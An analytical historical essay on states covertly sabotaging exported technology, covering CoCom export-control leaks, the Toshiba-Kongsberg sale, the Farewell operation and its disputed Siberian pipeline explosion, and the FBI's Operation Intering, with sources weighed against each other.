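# Covert sabotage of exported technology as a means of denial, and the cost of letting working equipment through

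## What sabotage of exported technology is, and why some of the goods must work

In covert sabotage of exported technology, a state secretly alters goods, software or designs that a rival state is buying or stealing, so that they fail or mislead their users, and hides its role. This is one means of technology denial, which covers anything a state does to keep a rival from obtaining, making or using a technology. The usual means is an export control, a public law that forbids or licenses the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to listed buyers or countries. The United States now applies export controls, chiefly against China, to the advanced chips that run AI systems and the machines that make those chips, and it again faces the Cold War question of what to do about secret purchases.

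A government that discovers such a purchase can block it, watch it, or alter the goods. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss, an economic adviser on the US National Security Council, describes a purchase that was blocked in the 1970s. The Commerce Department found that Soviet intelligence had set up a dummy corporation to buy one embargoed computer. Officials intercepted the shipping container and put sandbags and a rude note in it. The Soviets lost the computer, but they also learned that this route was no longer safe. If the officials had only watched, they might have learned the names of the people and firms involved, but the Soviets would have received the computer. Altering the goods is meant to deny the buyer the technology while still gathering intelligence. The sale goes through and the buyer continues to reveal what he wants and how he gets it, but the machine that arrives does not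 do its job.

States tamper with goods for other purposes too. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and foreign governments bought machines whose messages the two services could read. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. A rigged pager has to work until the attack, while a cipher machine sold for espionage has to keep working for as long as possible, and the spies benefit from every further order. Sabotage for denial is harder to hide, because the failures that do the damage are also evidence that someone has tampered with the goods.

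### Why export controls leak

Sabotage is worth considering only because export controls leak. The longest record of such leaks comes from CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its lists covered atomic goods, munitions and dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses.

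Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom, which had no treaty, as a gentlemen's agreement in which members could restrict something only by unanimous agreement, and each kept the right to follow its own laws and depart from the common standard. A permanent staff of about a dozen ran it on roughly $500,000 a year. Before 1976 they had no computer system, no military advisers and no means of gathering their own intelligence.

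Members could also request exceptions by arguing that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, and the sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington sought more exceptions, so did its partners, some of which ignored the rules altogether.

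Unlike exceptions, diversion is unlawful. It means sending controlled goods to a forbidden user through false papers, front companies or third countries. The best-known case began when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached a small Japanese trading company called Wako Koeki. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group, supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million under a deal made in April 1981. Each machine stood two storeys high, could control movement along nine axes at once, and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The buyers wanted smoother propellers, which make a submarine quieter and harder to track.

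CoCom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a different model, with two axes, to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controls were for the simpler machine. Both ministries approved. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees converted the machines back to the forbidden specification at the Leningrad factory. Four smaller five-axis machines, described as drilling machines, followed for $10.7 million. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that when Soviet officials visited the Japanese plant, engineers showed them the simple functions during working hours and the real ones after everybody had gone home.

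Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. An employee of Wako Koeki seems to have tried to blackmail his colleagues and then written to CoCom; in another version, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. Estimates of the harm to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, which mostly shows how little anyone could measure. The executives who stood trial received light punishment. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* that the Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives only over later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out.

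In October 1987 the Norwegian police reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, and that many of the machines had gone to military plants. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* added that, of the countries involved, only West Germany had co-operated with the inquiry. Toshiba Machine had at first turned the Soviets down but, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

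Even when Western customs officers catch a diversion, they may stop only part of the shipment. In late 1983 and early 1984, West German and Swedish officials seized American VAX computers on their way to the Soviet Union through South Africa. They recovered seven of the fifteen containers, a Pentagon official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984), and the rest got through.

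CoCom may still have had some effect. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, and a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon's head of export controls that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The study puts more weight on the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing and spreading the technology it did obtain. This matters for sabotage too, because a working machine does less harm when its buyer is less able to make use of it.

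### How the Soviet Union bought

The Soviet system for acquiring Western technology was large and orderly, and that order later made it open to sabotage. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, is the fullest public description of the system. It drew on documents from a KGB officer whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which oversaw all weapons development, headed the system. Design bureaus in twelve industries sent in requests for foreign equipment and papers, and the commission turned these into shopping lists. Each entry described the item and named the ministry that wanted it, the agency that was to get it and often a likely supplier. The commission also set a budget for each item, such as more than 1.25 million roubles (over $3.5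 million) for an American Mark 46 torpedo and more than 50,000 roubles for a radio from a U-2 spy plane. About half a billion roubles a year was available for such purchases.

Several agencies worked from the lists. The KGB's department for scientific and technical intelligence, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers. Some 300 of them served abroad in sections called Line X, typically under cover as science attachés or trade officials. (Weiss dates the directorate to 1970, while *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates it to 1963.) Military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their duties. It met far more of the requests from several defence industries than the KGB did.

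According to a 1982 Congressional Research Service publication, Eastern European intelligence services bought and stole technology for Moscow, and the Soviets paid them partly in military equipment and weapons. Westerners tended to see Poles and Hungarians as less of a threat than Russians, and they could travel more freely than Russians in some countries, including the United States. The Polish service, for instance, ran William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, as an agent from 1978 to 1981. The Pentagon estimated that his material advanced Soviet radar technology by about five years.

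The commission mainly wanted single items for reverse engineering, in which Soviet engineers took a product apart to learn how to make it. A separate programme under the Ministry of Foreign Trade bought equipment in quantity for production lines, and acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about a decade. It relied heavily on independent smugglers. Richard Mueller, the West German trader behind the VAX shipment, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. Smugglers like him made their contracts in Moscow, took payment by letter of credit and arranged the front companies and shipping themselves, so Soviet officials ran little risk. A saboteur faces a different problem in each programme, because engineers will examine an altered sample closely, while an altered production machine has to run day after day beside others of its kind.

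Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that all the collectors together met about one-third of the commission's requirements in a year. The figures may not conflict, since the first covers a single service over a longer period and the second is an annual rate for all collectors. By either figure, many requirements remained unmet. The commission had listed them, so anyone who obtained the lists would know what the Soviets still lacked and roughly what they would pay for it.

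### The dilemma, and a wartime precedent

Suppose a false supplier, secretly run by an intelligence service, sells ten machines to a rival's purchasing agents. If all ten break down, the buyer will suspect the supplier, recheck its other goods, and order elsewhere. If nine run well, the buyer has nine good machines that export controls were meant to keep from him. These working units, meaning those that reach him unaltered and usable, add to the leakage, which is the working technology that reaches the target through gaps in the controls or through the sabotage operation itself. Some of the goods must therefore work, although each one that does helps the rival. The FBI faced this problem in Operation Intering, in which it mixed working and altered goods.

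The Soviets judged their suppliers by results. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that the Soviets looked at a smuggler's contacts and record before taking him on, and that they valued above all the ability to deliver on time, near the agreed price and without complications. Some smugglers also installed and serviced what they sold, so they could not simply disappear when a machine failed. Kongsberg, for example, signed a five-year service agreement for its controls in Leningrad.

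Intelligence services had faced the same problem before with information. During the Second World War MI5, the British security service, caught German spies and turned many of them into double agents, people who appear to serve one intelligence service while working for its opponent. Their German controllers expected reports, and an agent who sent nothing, or nothing true, would soon have lost their trust. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, hence "double cross") decided what true information could go to the enemy. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, described the work in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he wrote in 1945 and published in 1972. According to Masterman, an agent had to earn the Germans' trust with true information, often over years, before the British could use him for a large lie. The true information that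 such an agent hands over to seem credible is called feed material. The term also covers the working goods that a false supplier delivers for the same reason.

The safest feed material was true information that arrived too late to use. On the night before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the British let Juan Pujol, the double agent they called Garbo, radio the Germans an accurate warning that left them no time to act. It did the Allies almost no harm, and it helped Pujol persuade the Germans days later that the main invasion was still to come, near Calais.

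The precedent shows that feed material can be worth giving away, but it makes the case for sabotage look stronger than it is, for two reasons. News of a landing loses its value within hours, whereas a working milling machine can cut propellers for years, and engineers can copy it. The Germans also had almost no spies in Britain whom MI5 did not control, so they had little to check the reports against. By contrast, Soviet ministries bought through several services at once. CIA analysts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the ministries did this partly to avoid depending on a single channel. A buyer with a good machine from one supplier and a bad one from another can compare them.

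People who accept all this still disagree about whether sabotage is worth attempting. Weiss argued most plainly that it adds to export controls. In January 1982 he proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply Line X with goods that would pass as genuine and later fail. He argued that the plan would succeed even if it were exposed, because the suspicious Soviets would then reject everything Line X brought home. The best-known argument that sabotage backfires is in *State of War* (2006), in which the journalist James Risen charged that a CIA scheme to pass flawed nuclear designs to Iran might have helped the Iranians. Others would rely on open controls and better checks. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, want exported AI chips to have location verification, a technical check on where a chip is that the buyer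 knows about. The sponsors were making a case for tracking rather than responding to Weiss, but they still have to answer *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which argues that controls on China will weaken with time as CoCom's did, and that Chinese firms, unlike Soviet ones, are making good use of what gets through.

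## The case for sabotage: the Farewell operation against Soviet buyers

Gus Weiss worked on export controls for years before he proposed sabotage. In late 1973 he led a review for President Nixon of which computers the United States could prudently sell to communist countries. The directive that followed in March 1974 allowed sales of somewhat more powerful machines than before but banned the largest, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons and for work on codes. Weiss writes that Soviet engineers then had to build such computers themselves, with whatever Line X, the KGB's technology collectors, could steal.

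Advocates argue that sabotage adds to such a ban because the ban drives the buyer into secret purchases. A customer who buys through a front company usually can't return a faulty machine or sue its maker, as an open customer can, and if he complains in public he admits what he was doing. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, adds a moral argument in *Tech sabotage during the Cold War*. He says that the United States did not tamper with technology it sold abroad, and that the Soviets took the consequences of stealing.

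A saboteur also has to know what the buyer will look for next. In the early 1970s Weiss could not persuade intelligence officials that an organised Soviet effort existed. They told him they had no evidence or sources. In 1981 they gained a source, Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell.

### Vetrov's documents

Vetrov was an engineer and KGB officer who spied in Paris from 1965 to 1970. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), he crashed his car there while drunk, and a French electronics executive named Jacques Prévost helped him hide the accident from his superiors. Prévost also worked with the Direction de la Surveillance du Territoire (DST), the French counter-espionage service. Ten years later, Vetrov had a desk job in Moscow evaluating what Line X officers sent home. He contacted Prévost and offered to spy.

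The DST was not supposed to operate abroad, but Vetrov preferred it because he believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. He delivered his material in a Moscow market, where he swapped shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché. The CIA provided a pen that he could use to photograph papers. He never asked for money. Weiss says he acted for ideological reasons, while Kostin and Raynaud's biography of him, *Farewell*, describes a stalled career, a troubled marriage and heavy drinking.

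Weiss counts 4,000 documents. Oleson and the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) count roughly 4,000 pages, which would be a much smaller haul. Weiss writes that the papers named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. They also included summary reports on what Directorate T, the parent body of Line X, had sought, obtained and still lacked. Western governments could use the names to break up the network, and the list of unmet requirements made sabotage possible.

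President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source on 19 July 1981, privately at an economic summit in Ottawa. Reagan's diary entry for that day, as Malicious Life quotes it, mentions only a conversation with Mitterrand about economic policy and interest rates. The French passed the papers to the CIA through Vice President Bush, and Reed writes that they arrived in August.

### Matching altered goods to the list

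Weiss read the papers that autumn. He dates his meeting with Casey, the CIA's director, to January 1982. Reed puts it in December 1981 and says Casey took the plan to Reagan in January. Both say Reagan was enthusiastic. Nobody wrote a memorandum of the decision or, according to Reed, of the project as a whole, because many intelligence officials distrusted the security of the National Security Council's new computer system.

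Few people knew of the plan. Oleson names the secretaries of state, defence and commerce and the director of the FBI. Casey kept it from Congress and from White House officials who favoured détente, since any of them might have stopped it by going to Reagan or the press. The task force that carried it out also bypassed sceptical senior CIA officials.

The CIA's project leader and his staff began by comparing the Soviet requirements with export licence applications and other intelligence to see what Line X wanted and where it might look for it. American firms then helped prepare altered versions of those items, and the agencies placed them where Soviet collectors would find them. The FBI handled the operation inside the United States and the CIA abroad. Weiss calls it a model of co-operation between agencies.

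Oleson, citing the historian Derek Leebaert, gives an example of industry's part. The president of Texas Instruments allowed the CIA to put one of the firm's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam, where the Soviets would intercept it. The machine had been altered to work properly for a few months, long enough to win its users' trust. Because it served first as feed material and then as the sabotage, the Americans did not have to hand over a second, sound machine to make it credible. The Soviets still got some months of useful work from it, and they may have examined it while it was running well.

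Weiss writes that altered computer chips went into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also says the Pentagon supplied misleading information on stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. He says of the Soviet space shuttle only that it was a rejected NASA design.

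The shuttle is an odd item to count as sabotage, because a design that NASA rejected could still work. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew successfully without a crew in November 1988. If the Soviets did take its shape from NASA papers, the Americans may have wasted Soviet money by encouraging an expensive project, or they may have saved Soviet engineers some work, but Weiss does not discuss which.

### How much of this has documents behind it

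Weiss gives no quantities, dates, makers or factory names for the altered goods. The seven notes to his article, which the CIA's journal published in 1996, cite memoirs, histories, a 1995 book by Peter Schweizer on Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, and a conversation with James Fletcher, the administrator of NASA. None cites a government record of the operation. Weiss introduces the programme by saying that the magazine Aviation Week had already reported it. A former official sworn to secrecy would have good reason to rely on published accounts, but readers cannot tell which items Weiss knew at first hand and which he had read about.

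The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) summarised a March 1986 Aviation Week report that the Pentagon and the CIA were running a deception programme affecting 15 to 20 projects, including the Strategic Defense Initiative (Reagan's planned missile shield), the Air Force's stealth aircraft and a new Navy attack plane. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* adds that the Defense Department had misstated performance figures and other technical data for more than two years, including data on high-speed microchips. Four senators took the matter to the Senate's intelligence committee because the false figures also misled Congress and the public. These reports support Weiss's account of misleading information, but neither summary mentions altered chips, turbines or factory plans.

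Some declassified papers show officials using Soviet requirements to protect American secrets. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA from 1982 to 1986, welcomed NASA's first steps to restrict its sensitive data and promised to send NASA a list of the Soviet requirements that concerned it. An agency can use such a list to decide what to guard most closely, without anyone altering any technology.

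The CIA also lost the person best placed to report how the altered goods performed. Vetrov's job was to evaluate Line X's collection, but his spying ended in February 1982, and Reed says the shipments began within a few months of Reagan's approval in January. Early that year Vetrov had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in Moscow and wounded the woman he was having an affair with. A court sentenced him to 12 years. An incautious letter to his wife then led the KGB to question him about espionage, and the Soviet authorities executed him in January 1983. The CIA may have had another source and kept it secret. If it didn't, its officers were matching goods to an aging list, with no one inside to tell them whether a chip had failed or a factory had stopped.

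In his most concrete example of denial, Weiss credits an export control, the 1974 directive, rather than altered goods. He cites Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote that the Soviet Union trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had no supercomputer of its own. Weiss says this was because Line X never obtained the designs, Soviet scientists could not build such a machine alone, and the directive had stopped Western help.

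### Breaking up Line X

The best-attested damage to the Soviet effort came from identifying its officers and sources. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments and their intelligence services, and Weiss writes that about 200 Soviet officers and their sources were expelled or compromised as a result. Oleson counts 47 people whom France expelled and another 150 Line X officers whom other countries expelled over the following year, and says that the KGB hurriedly withdrew a further 200. Western services also caught people the Soviets had recruited, including Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had passed on information about the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, the head of planning at the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, who had passed on details of the Tornado fighter.

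Weiss says that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". That is probably too strong for Soviet collection as a whole, because he concedes that some military intelligence officers escaped exposure, and the Soviets also relied on the eastern European services, which were separate organisations. Expulsions on this scale would still have hurt Line X badly.

Expelling the Soviet officers would have destroyed their network without any sabotage, and doing so at once was the obvious response when the Farewell documents arrived. Weiss advised against it, according to a column by William Safire of the New York Times, reprinted in the Taipei Times. Safire had worked in the Nixon White House at the same time as Weiss. The sabotage required officers who could carry altered chips home, so each month it continued, the network also went on collecting real secrets. Advocates can answer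 that the United States first used the network and then destroyed it. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much damage the altered goods did before the expulsions, and Weiss offers no estimate of that.

### Why Weiss thought he could not lose

Weiss claimed that the plan would succeed even if exposed, which he thought was rare in espionage. The altered goods would fail in use if the Soviets noticed nothing. If a double agent warned the KGB that the Americans were tampering with Line X's purchases, he expected the Soviets to throw away sound goods along with the bad.

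Oleson quotes a milder version from a magazine article by Alex French, a friend of Weiss who had access to his private writings. In it, the Soviets, once warned, have to test and retest every troublesome unit, which causes delay and quarrels over blame. This version requires less suspicion from the Soviets, since a ministry that spends weeks checking each stolen machine loses time even if it keeps them all.

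The stronger argument assumes, among other things, that Soviet engineers could not separate sound goods from altered ones at a reasonable cost. Reed says the chips were made to pass acceptance tests and fail only later and irregularly, which would have made sorting harder. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times in *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases. He may have been defending his old employer, and even a thorough check can miss a fault that appears months later.

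Weiss's argument also requires Soviet officials to have doubted technology acquired before the sabotage began. Line X had been collecting since 1970, and the Americans altered nothing based on Vetrov's documents before 1982. A Soviet official who knew when the tampering began could have kept trusting twelve years of earlier acquisitions. Safire assumes this did not happen, writing that all the software the KGB had stolen for years became suspect. For Weiss's argument to hold, Soviet officials must either not have known the date or have been too frightened to rely on it.

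Sabotage could also work only if the Soviets had no better source of technology. If they rejected Line X's goods but trusted those of military intelligence or independent smugglers, Weiss would have discredited only one of several suppliers. The Soviets also had to accept the loss quietly. Reed and Safire both say that Moscow could not protest without admitting theft. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, disputed this in the paper's *Farewell Dossier: Wrong in a Big Way*. If the operation had caused a large explosion, he wrote, the Soviets could have taken the matter to the United Nations as a propaganda triumph, or retaliated in kind.

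Weiss's claim that the United States "still could not lose" also overlooks two possible losses. Exposure might have endangered Vetrov, if a Russian investigator had asked how the Americans knew what to alter. The Americans also would not have recovered any working equipment they had already given away to make their suppliers credible. Both losses might be small beside the gains.

The two insiders also disagree about what happened. Weiss writes in 1996 that the Soviets never detected the programme. Reed says that they discovered it in 1985 and that general distrust was the goal from the start. If Weiss is right, distrust was a fallback that the United States never needed, and later events cannot show whether it would have worked. If Reed is right, it was the main effect, and Soviet records should contain traces of it, such as orders to retest equipment or stopped projects. Oleson, relying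 on an online documentary, reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the KGB, warned the agency's Soviet rival that the Americans might be feeding it shuttle data. This is close to the leak Weiss had imagined, but Ames began spying only in 1985, when the operation was largely over.

### Did the operation blow up a pipeline?

The most famous claim about the Farewell operation is that sabotaged software blew up a gas pipeline in Siberia. It rests almost entirely on Reed's 2004 book, *At the Abyss*. Reed writes that the Soviets wanted computer controls for a new pipeline to carry natural gas from the Urengoi field to western Europe. The United States refused to sell them the software, so the KGB sent someone to steal it from a Canadian supplier. Vetrov had tipped off American intelligence, which altered the program with the help of some Canadians. The software ran the pipeline well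 at first, then raised the pressure beyond what the joints and welds could bear. Reed calls the result the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space. He says the Air Force's intelligence chief estimated it at three kilotons, and that officials feared a missile launch or a small nuclear test until Weiss told them not to worry.

Reed had no direct part in the operation. He joined the council's staff in January 1982 and drew on unpublished notes by Weiss, who, he says, took 20 years to explain that remark in the corridor. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the book came out, so historians could not question him about it. Safire's column made the story famous in February 2004, but Safire took it from Reed's book, so he is not an independent source. Reed also said the CIA had approved publication, according to a report that The Moscow Times carried as *CIA Sabotage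 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. The agency's reviewers check memoirs for secrets and do not certify their accuracy.

Weiss's own article mentions flawed turbines on an unnamed gas pipeline, but not an explosion, altered control software or Canada. He may still have been bound to keep the rest secret in 1996, or the story may have grown between the article and the private notes, or between the notes and the book.

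Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, told The Moscow Times that Reed's account was "rubbish". He described a fire about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk in April of that year, and said he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year. A government commission blamed the builders, who had laid the pipe without the bend that would let it expand and contract, and without the weights to hold it down in marshy ground. The pipe expanded and rose out of the swamp on a warm day, then shrank in the cold of the night, snapped and threw off a spark. The flames set fire to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and crews repaired the damage in a day. The lines served Chelyabinsk and were not part of the export route. Pchelintsev had an obvious interest in denying that the Americans had fooled the KGB, but he gave a place, a month and a mechanism that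 a researcher could check.

The dates in Reed's account are also hard to reconcile. In an interview that Oleson quotes, Reed said the software ran normally for four or five months. If the first shipments left in March 1982, which is early for a plan Reagan approved in January, the failure would have come in July or August at the soonest. That rules out both the April fire near Tobolsk and the June explosion in Safire's column. Reed told an interviewer that the blast happened in the summer. The National Security Archive puts it around Halloween, which fits the shipping schedule better but contradicts both Reed and Safire.

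The pipeline may not have been finished in 1982. *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, an online essay that is strongly hostile to American policy, dates the start of work on the export line to mid-1982 and the laying of the last pipe to no later than July 1983. Crews started on the 40 compressors that push the gas along only after that, and the first gas reached Europe in January 1984. If these dates are right, there was no working export line to blow up in 1982, and Oleson's figure of billions of dollars in lost hard currency cannot be right. The sabotaged software might have run an older domestic line, but Reed says plainly that it ran the new one.

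Later writers have mostly sided with the doubters. The political scientist Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no press reports from 1982 of an explosion like the one Reed describes, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention it, and that technical experts thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time. *Cyber Attack* (2014), a post on an academic blog, objects that nobody has come forward to corroborate so enormous a blast. The National Security Archive, which retold Reed's story as fact, admitted that it had found no government documents on the explosion and filed requests for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Oleson wrote eleven years later that the government had released nothing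 to confirm the story. He considers the wider operation real but the explosion uncertain. He revised his article to meet redactions by the CIA's review board, so some part of the subject evidently remains secret.

The explosion probably did not happen as Reed describes it. If it did, it would show that altered software can wreck equipment, but not that sabotage kept the Soviets from acquiring a technology.

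Several kinds of record could settle the dispute. Reed says that infrared satellites detected the fire, so if he is right, the American warning logs for 1982 should give its time and position. Soviet construction and operating records would show whether the export line, or any line with stolen control software, was carrying gas at that place on that date. The commission's report on the Tobolsk fire would show whether Pchelintsev described its findings correctly. Proof of a large blast would not be enough, since Soviet gas lines also had ordinary accidents. Linking the blast to the software would require evidence from the CIA's operational files, the records of the Canadian supplier, whom Reed does not name, or the testimony of an engineer who worked on the program.

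## Operation Intering: how the FBI mixed working and altered goods

Weiss and Reed say little about how many working goods the Soviets received along with the altered ones. The FBI agents who ran Operation Intering, a sabotage scheme of the early 1980s, have talked about both kinds. Through an Austrian businessman, they sold the Soviet bloc American microchips and the machines for making them. They tampered with much of what they sold but left some of it working so that the customers would keep buying.

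Zach Dorfman, a national security reporter, told their story in Politico Magazine in August 2024, in *Moscow's Spies Were Stealing US Tech — Until the FBI Started a Sabotage Campaign*. Nobody had reported the operation before, according to PodRocket's *How the FBI Sabotaged Soviet Tech Spies with Zach Dorfman*. Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR* reprints long passages of the article. Dorfman said more about the agents' reasoning in a podcast interview, Lux Capital's *Silicon Valley’s secret industrial spy war*.

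### A businessman who posed as a crook

Rick Smith, an FBI counterintelligence agent, ran into the Austrian in a San Francisco bar and recognised him. The man, who lived in Silicon Valley and sold American electronics to customers in Europe, had walked into the city's Soviet consulate about a year earlier. Pastor adds in *The Secret of the Sabotaged Chips* that he had tried and failed to do legitimate business with the Soviets, and that his first contact with the FBI had produced little. Smith now suggested that he approach the Soviets again, this time posing as a crook who would sell them goods that American law barred them from receiving.

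The Austrian suited the part because he had a real business. His visit to the consulate probably helped too, since Soviet officials could confirm that he had come to them on his own. After a short training, he surprised Smith with how well he did. Bill Kinane, a retired agent who helped supervise the operation, said the Austrian did it for fun and hated the Russians, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The Austrian's name is still secret. He reportedly moved back to Europe after the Cold War and made a fortune in property.

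The FBI sent him to Vienna, where spies from both blocs worked on neutral ground. He got an appointment at the Soviet embassy and offered the latest microelectronics and computer equipment. The Soviets showed some interest, but Smith says they mainly wanted classified information. They referred him to the Bulgarians, who became his buyers. The East Germans and the Soviets were to get a share of the goods.

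The KGB commonly used this route. The Brush Pass' *How James Harper Became a One-Man Megasupplier of Illegal Tech to Moscow* describes an American who, from the mid-1970s, belonged to a ring that was paid to obtain prohibited goods for Poland, which often passed them on to Moscow. The referral brought the FBI willing customers but put another country between the goods and their final users. Dorfman told Lux Capital that the agents never knew for certain where the equipment went once behind the Iron Curtain.

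According to Dorfman's article, as quoted on Slashdot, the FBI wanted the operation to deliver faulty technology, drain the bloc's money, identify its intelligence officers and their American helpers, and show what the Soviets were after. Dorfman understands the name to be short for "international ring". In the Farewell operation, Casey's staff had worked from a stolen list of Soviet requirements, whereas the Austrian learned what his customers wanted from their orders. Dorfman says the agents used the Farewell papers, among other sources, to work out what an order might be for, but Smith could have started without those papers. Weiss credits the FBI with the domestic half of his own programme, so Intering may have been part of it, but Dorfman mentions only other, associated campaigns at the time.

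### Intact, altered, ruined or never sent

Dorfman asked the former agents how they had kept the buyers' trust without helping them overall. The agents had treated the goods in four ways.

The FBI shipped some goods intact. The Bulgarians were dealing with a man they could question and replace, and a customer who has had several good deliveries from a supplier is more likely to put a bad one down to chance. The intact goods therefore made possible everything else the FBI got from the operation, including further orders and names. They were also its most obvious drawback, and how serious that was depends on which goods the agents left unaltered. Shipping an ordinary component that Bulgaria could get from other smugglers did little harm, but shipping a working machine for a chip factory would have done more.

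Other goods worked, but badly. The article describes machine parts and microchips that would degrade over time, and precision tools that were very slightly inaccurate. These goods were the most useful to the FBI because they harmed the user without immediately discrediting the seller, and the buyer might spend months trying to get a tool to perform. However, a chip that degrades slowly is useful until it fails. Altering goods this way also required people who understood the technology and could guess what the buyer's engineers would notice. Dorfman thinks that spies and engineers rarely combine their knowledge at that level. If they guess wrong, the buyer either finds the fault or corrects it and has a good machine.

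A third group of goods was useless on arrival or soon afterwards. Ed Appel, a former senior FBI official, recalled damage that looked like wear and tear from the long journey. Other equipment suffered an apparently accidental voltage overload when the buyers plugged it in. The buyer had paid for equipment he could not run, and the FBI gave away much less than it would have with a working machine. But the failures hurt the Austrian's reputation. Customers might believe for a while that he was a careless shipper, but they would look for a better one if their crates kept arriving damaged. The variety of faults helped hide the sabotage, because a damaged case, a burnt-out circuit and a tool that will not hold its settings do not obviously have the same cause.

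Some orders never reached the Bulgarians. The FBI still learned what the Bulgarians wanted, and no technology leaked. An occasional loss might even have made the Austrian more convincing, because Western customs officers did catch real smugglers' shipments. But he would have lost his customers if he had often failed to deliver.

The buyers' financial losses were probably small. Dorfman puts the sales of altered goods in the millions of dollars. Even $10 million would have been less than one per cent of what the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission could spend on such purchases in a single year, at the exchange rate the Pentagon used. Any serious damage would have been to the work the equipment was bought for.

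### Why the FBI sold machines for making chips

A faulty machine in a chip factory can do more damage than a faulty chip, because it can spoil everything that passes through it rather than a single radar or missile. By then the state has also committed a building, a trained staff and years of planning. Dorfman says that the Soviets wanted both to steal Western electronics and to set up factories that could reproduce them. By selling flawed production equipment, the FBI hoped to disrupt the plan for factories before they had made anything. Pastor gives the example of altered "servo recorders", which a factory needs to make hard drives.

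Sabotage is also easier to hide in production machines than in finished devices. Danny Crichton, who interviewed Dorfman for Lux Capital, pointed out that a buyer who has never owned a high-precision tool cannot easily tell why it performs badly. The tool may be faulty, the operators may lack training, or the electricity supply may be poor.

A subtle fault can be hard to diagnose, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chip goes through 20 steps and each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying the 20 chances together, about 36 per cent of the chips come out good. If an altered machine cuts the success rate of one step to 80 per cent, the share of good chips falls to about 30 per cent. The managers see a poor factory doing somewhat worse, with 20 steps to investigate, and they may never have seen the line run properly. But the harm is also limited, because the factory still turns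 out about five-sixths of the good chips it would have made with a sound machine. To do more harm, the saboteur has to make the fault bigger, which makes it easier to trace.

All this assumes that the buyers ran the machines. The agents eventually concluded that the buyers only wanted the goods to take apart and copy, which eased the agents' worry that altered equipment might end up with civilian users. But it also weakens the case for much of what they did, because an engineer can learn a good deal from taking apart a machine that runs badly or not at all, such as one with a burnt-out circuit or one slightly out of adjustment. The sabotage hurts him if he copies the flaw without noticing it, or if the damage hides or destroys the part he most needs to understand. Even the goods that the FBI ruined may therefore have given away some of the technology.

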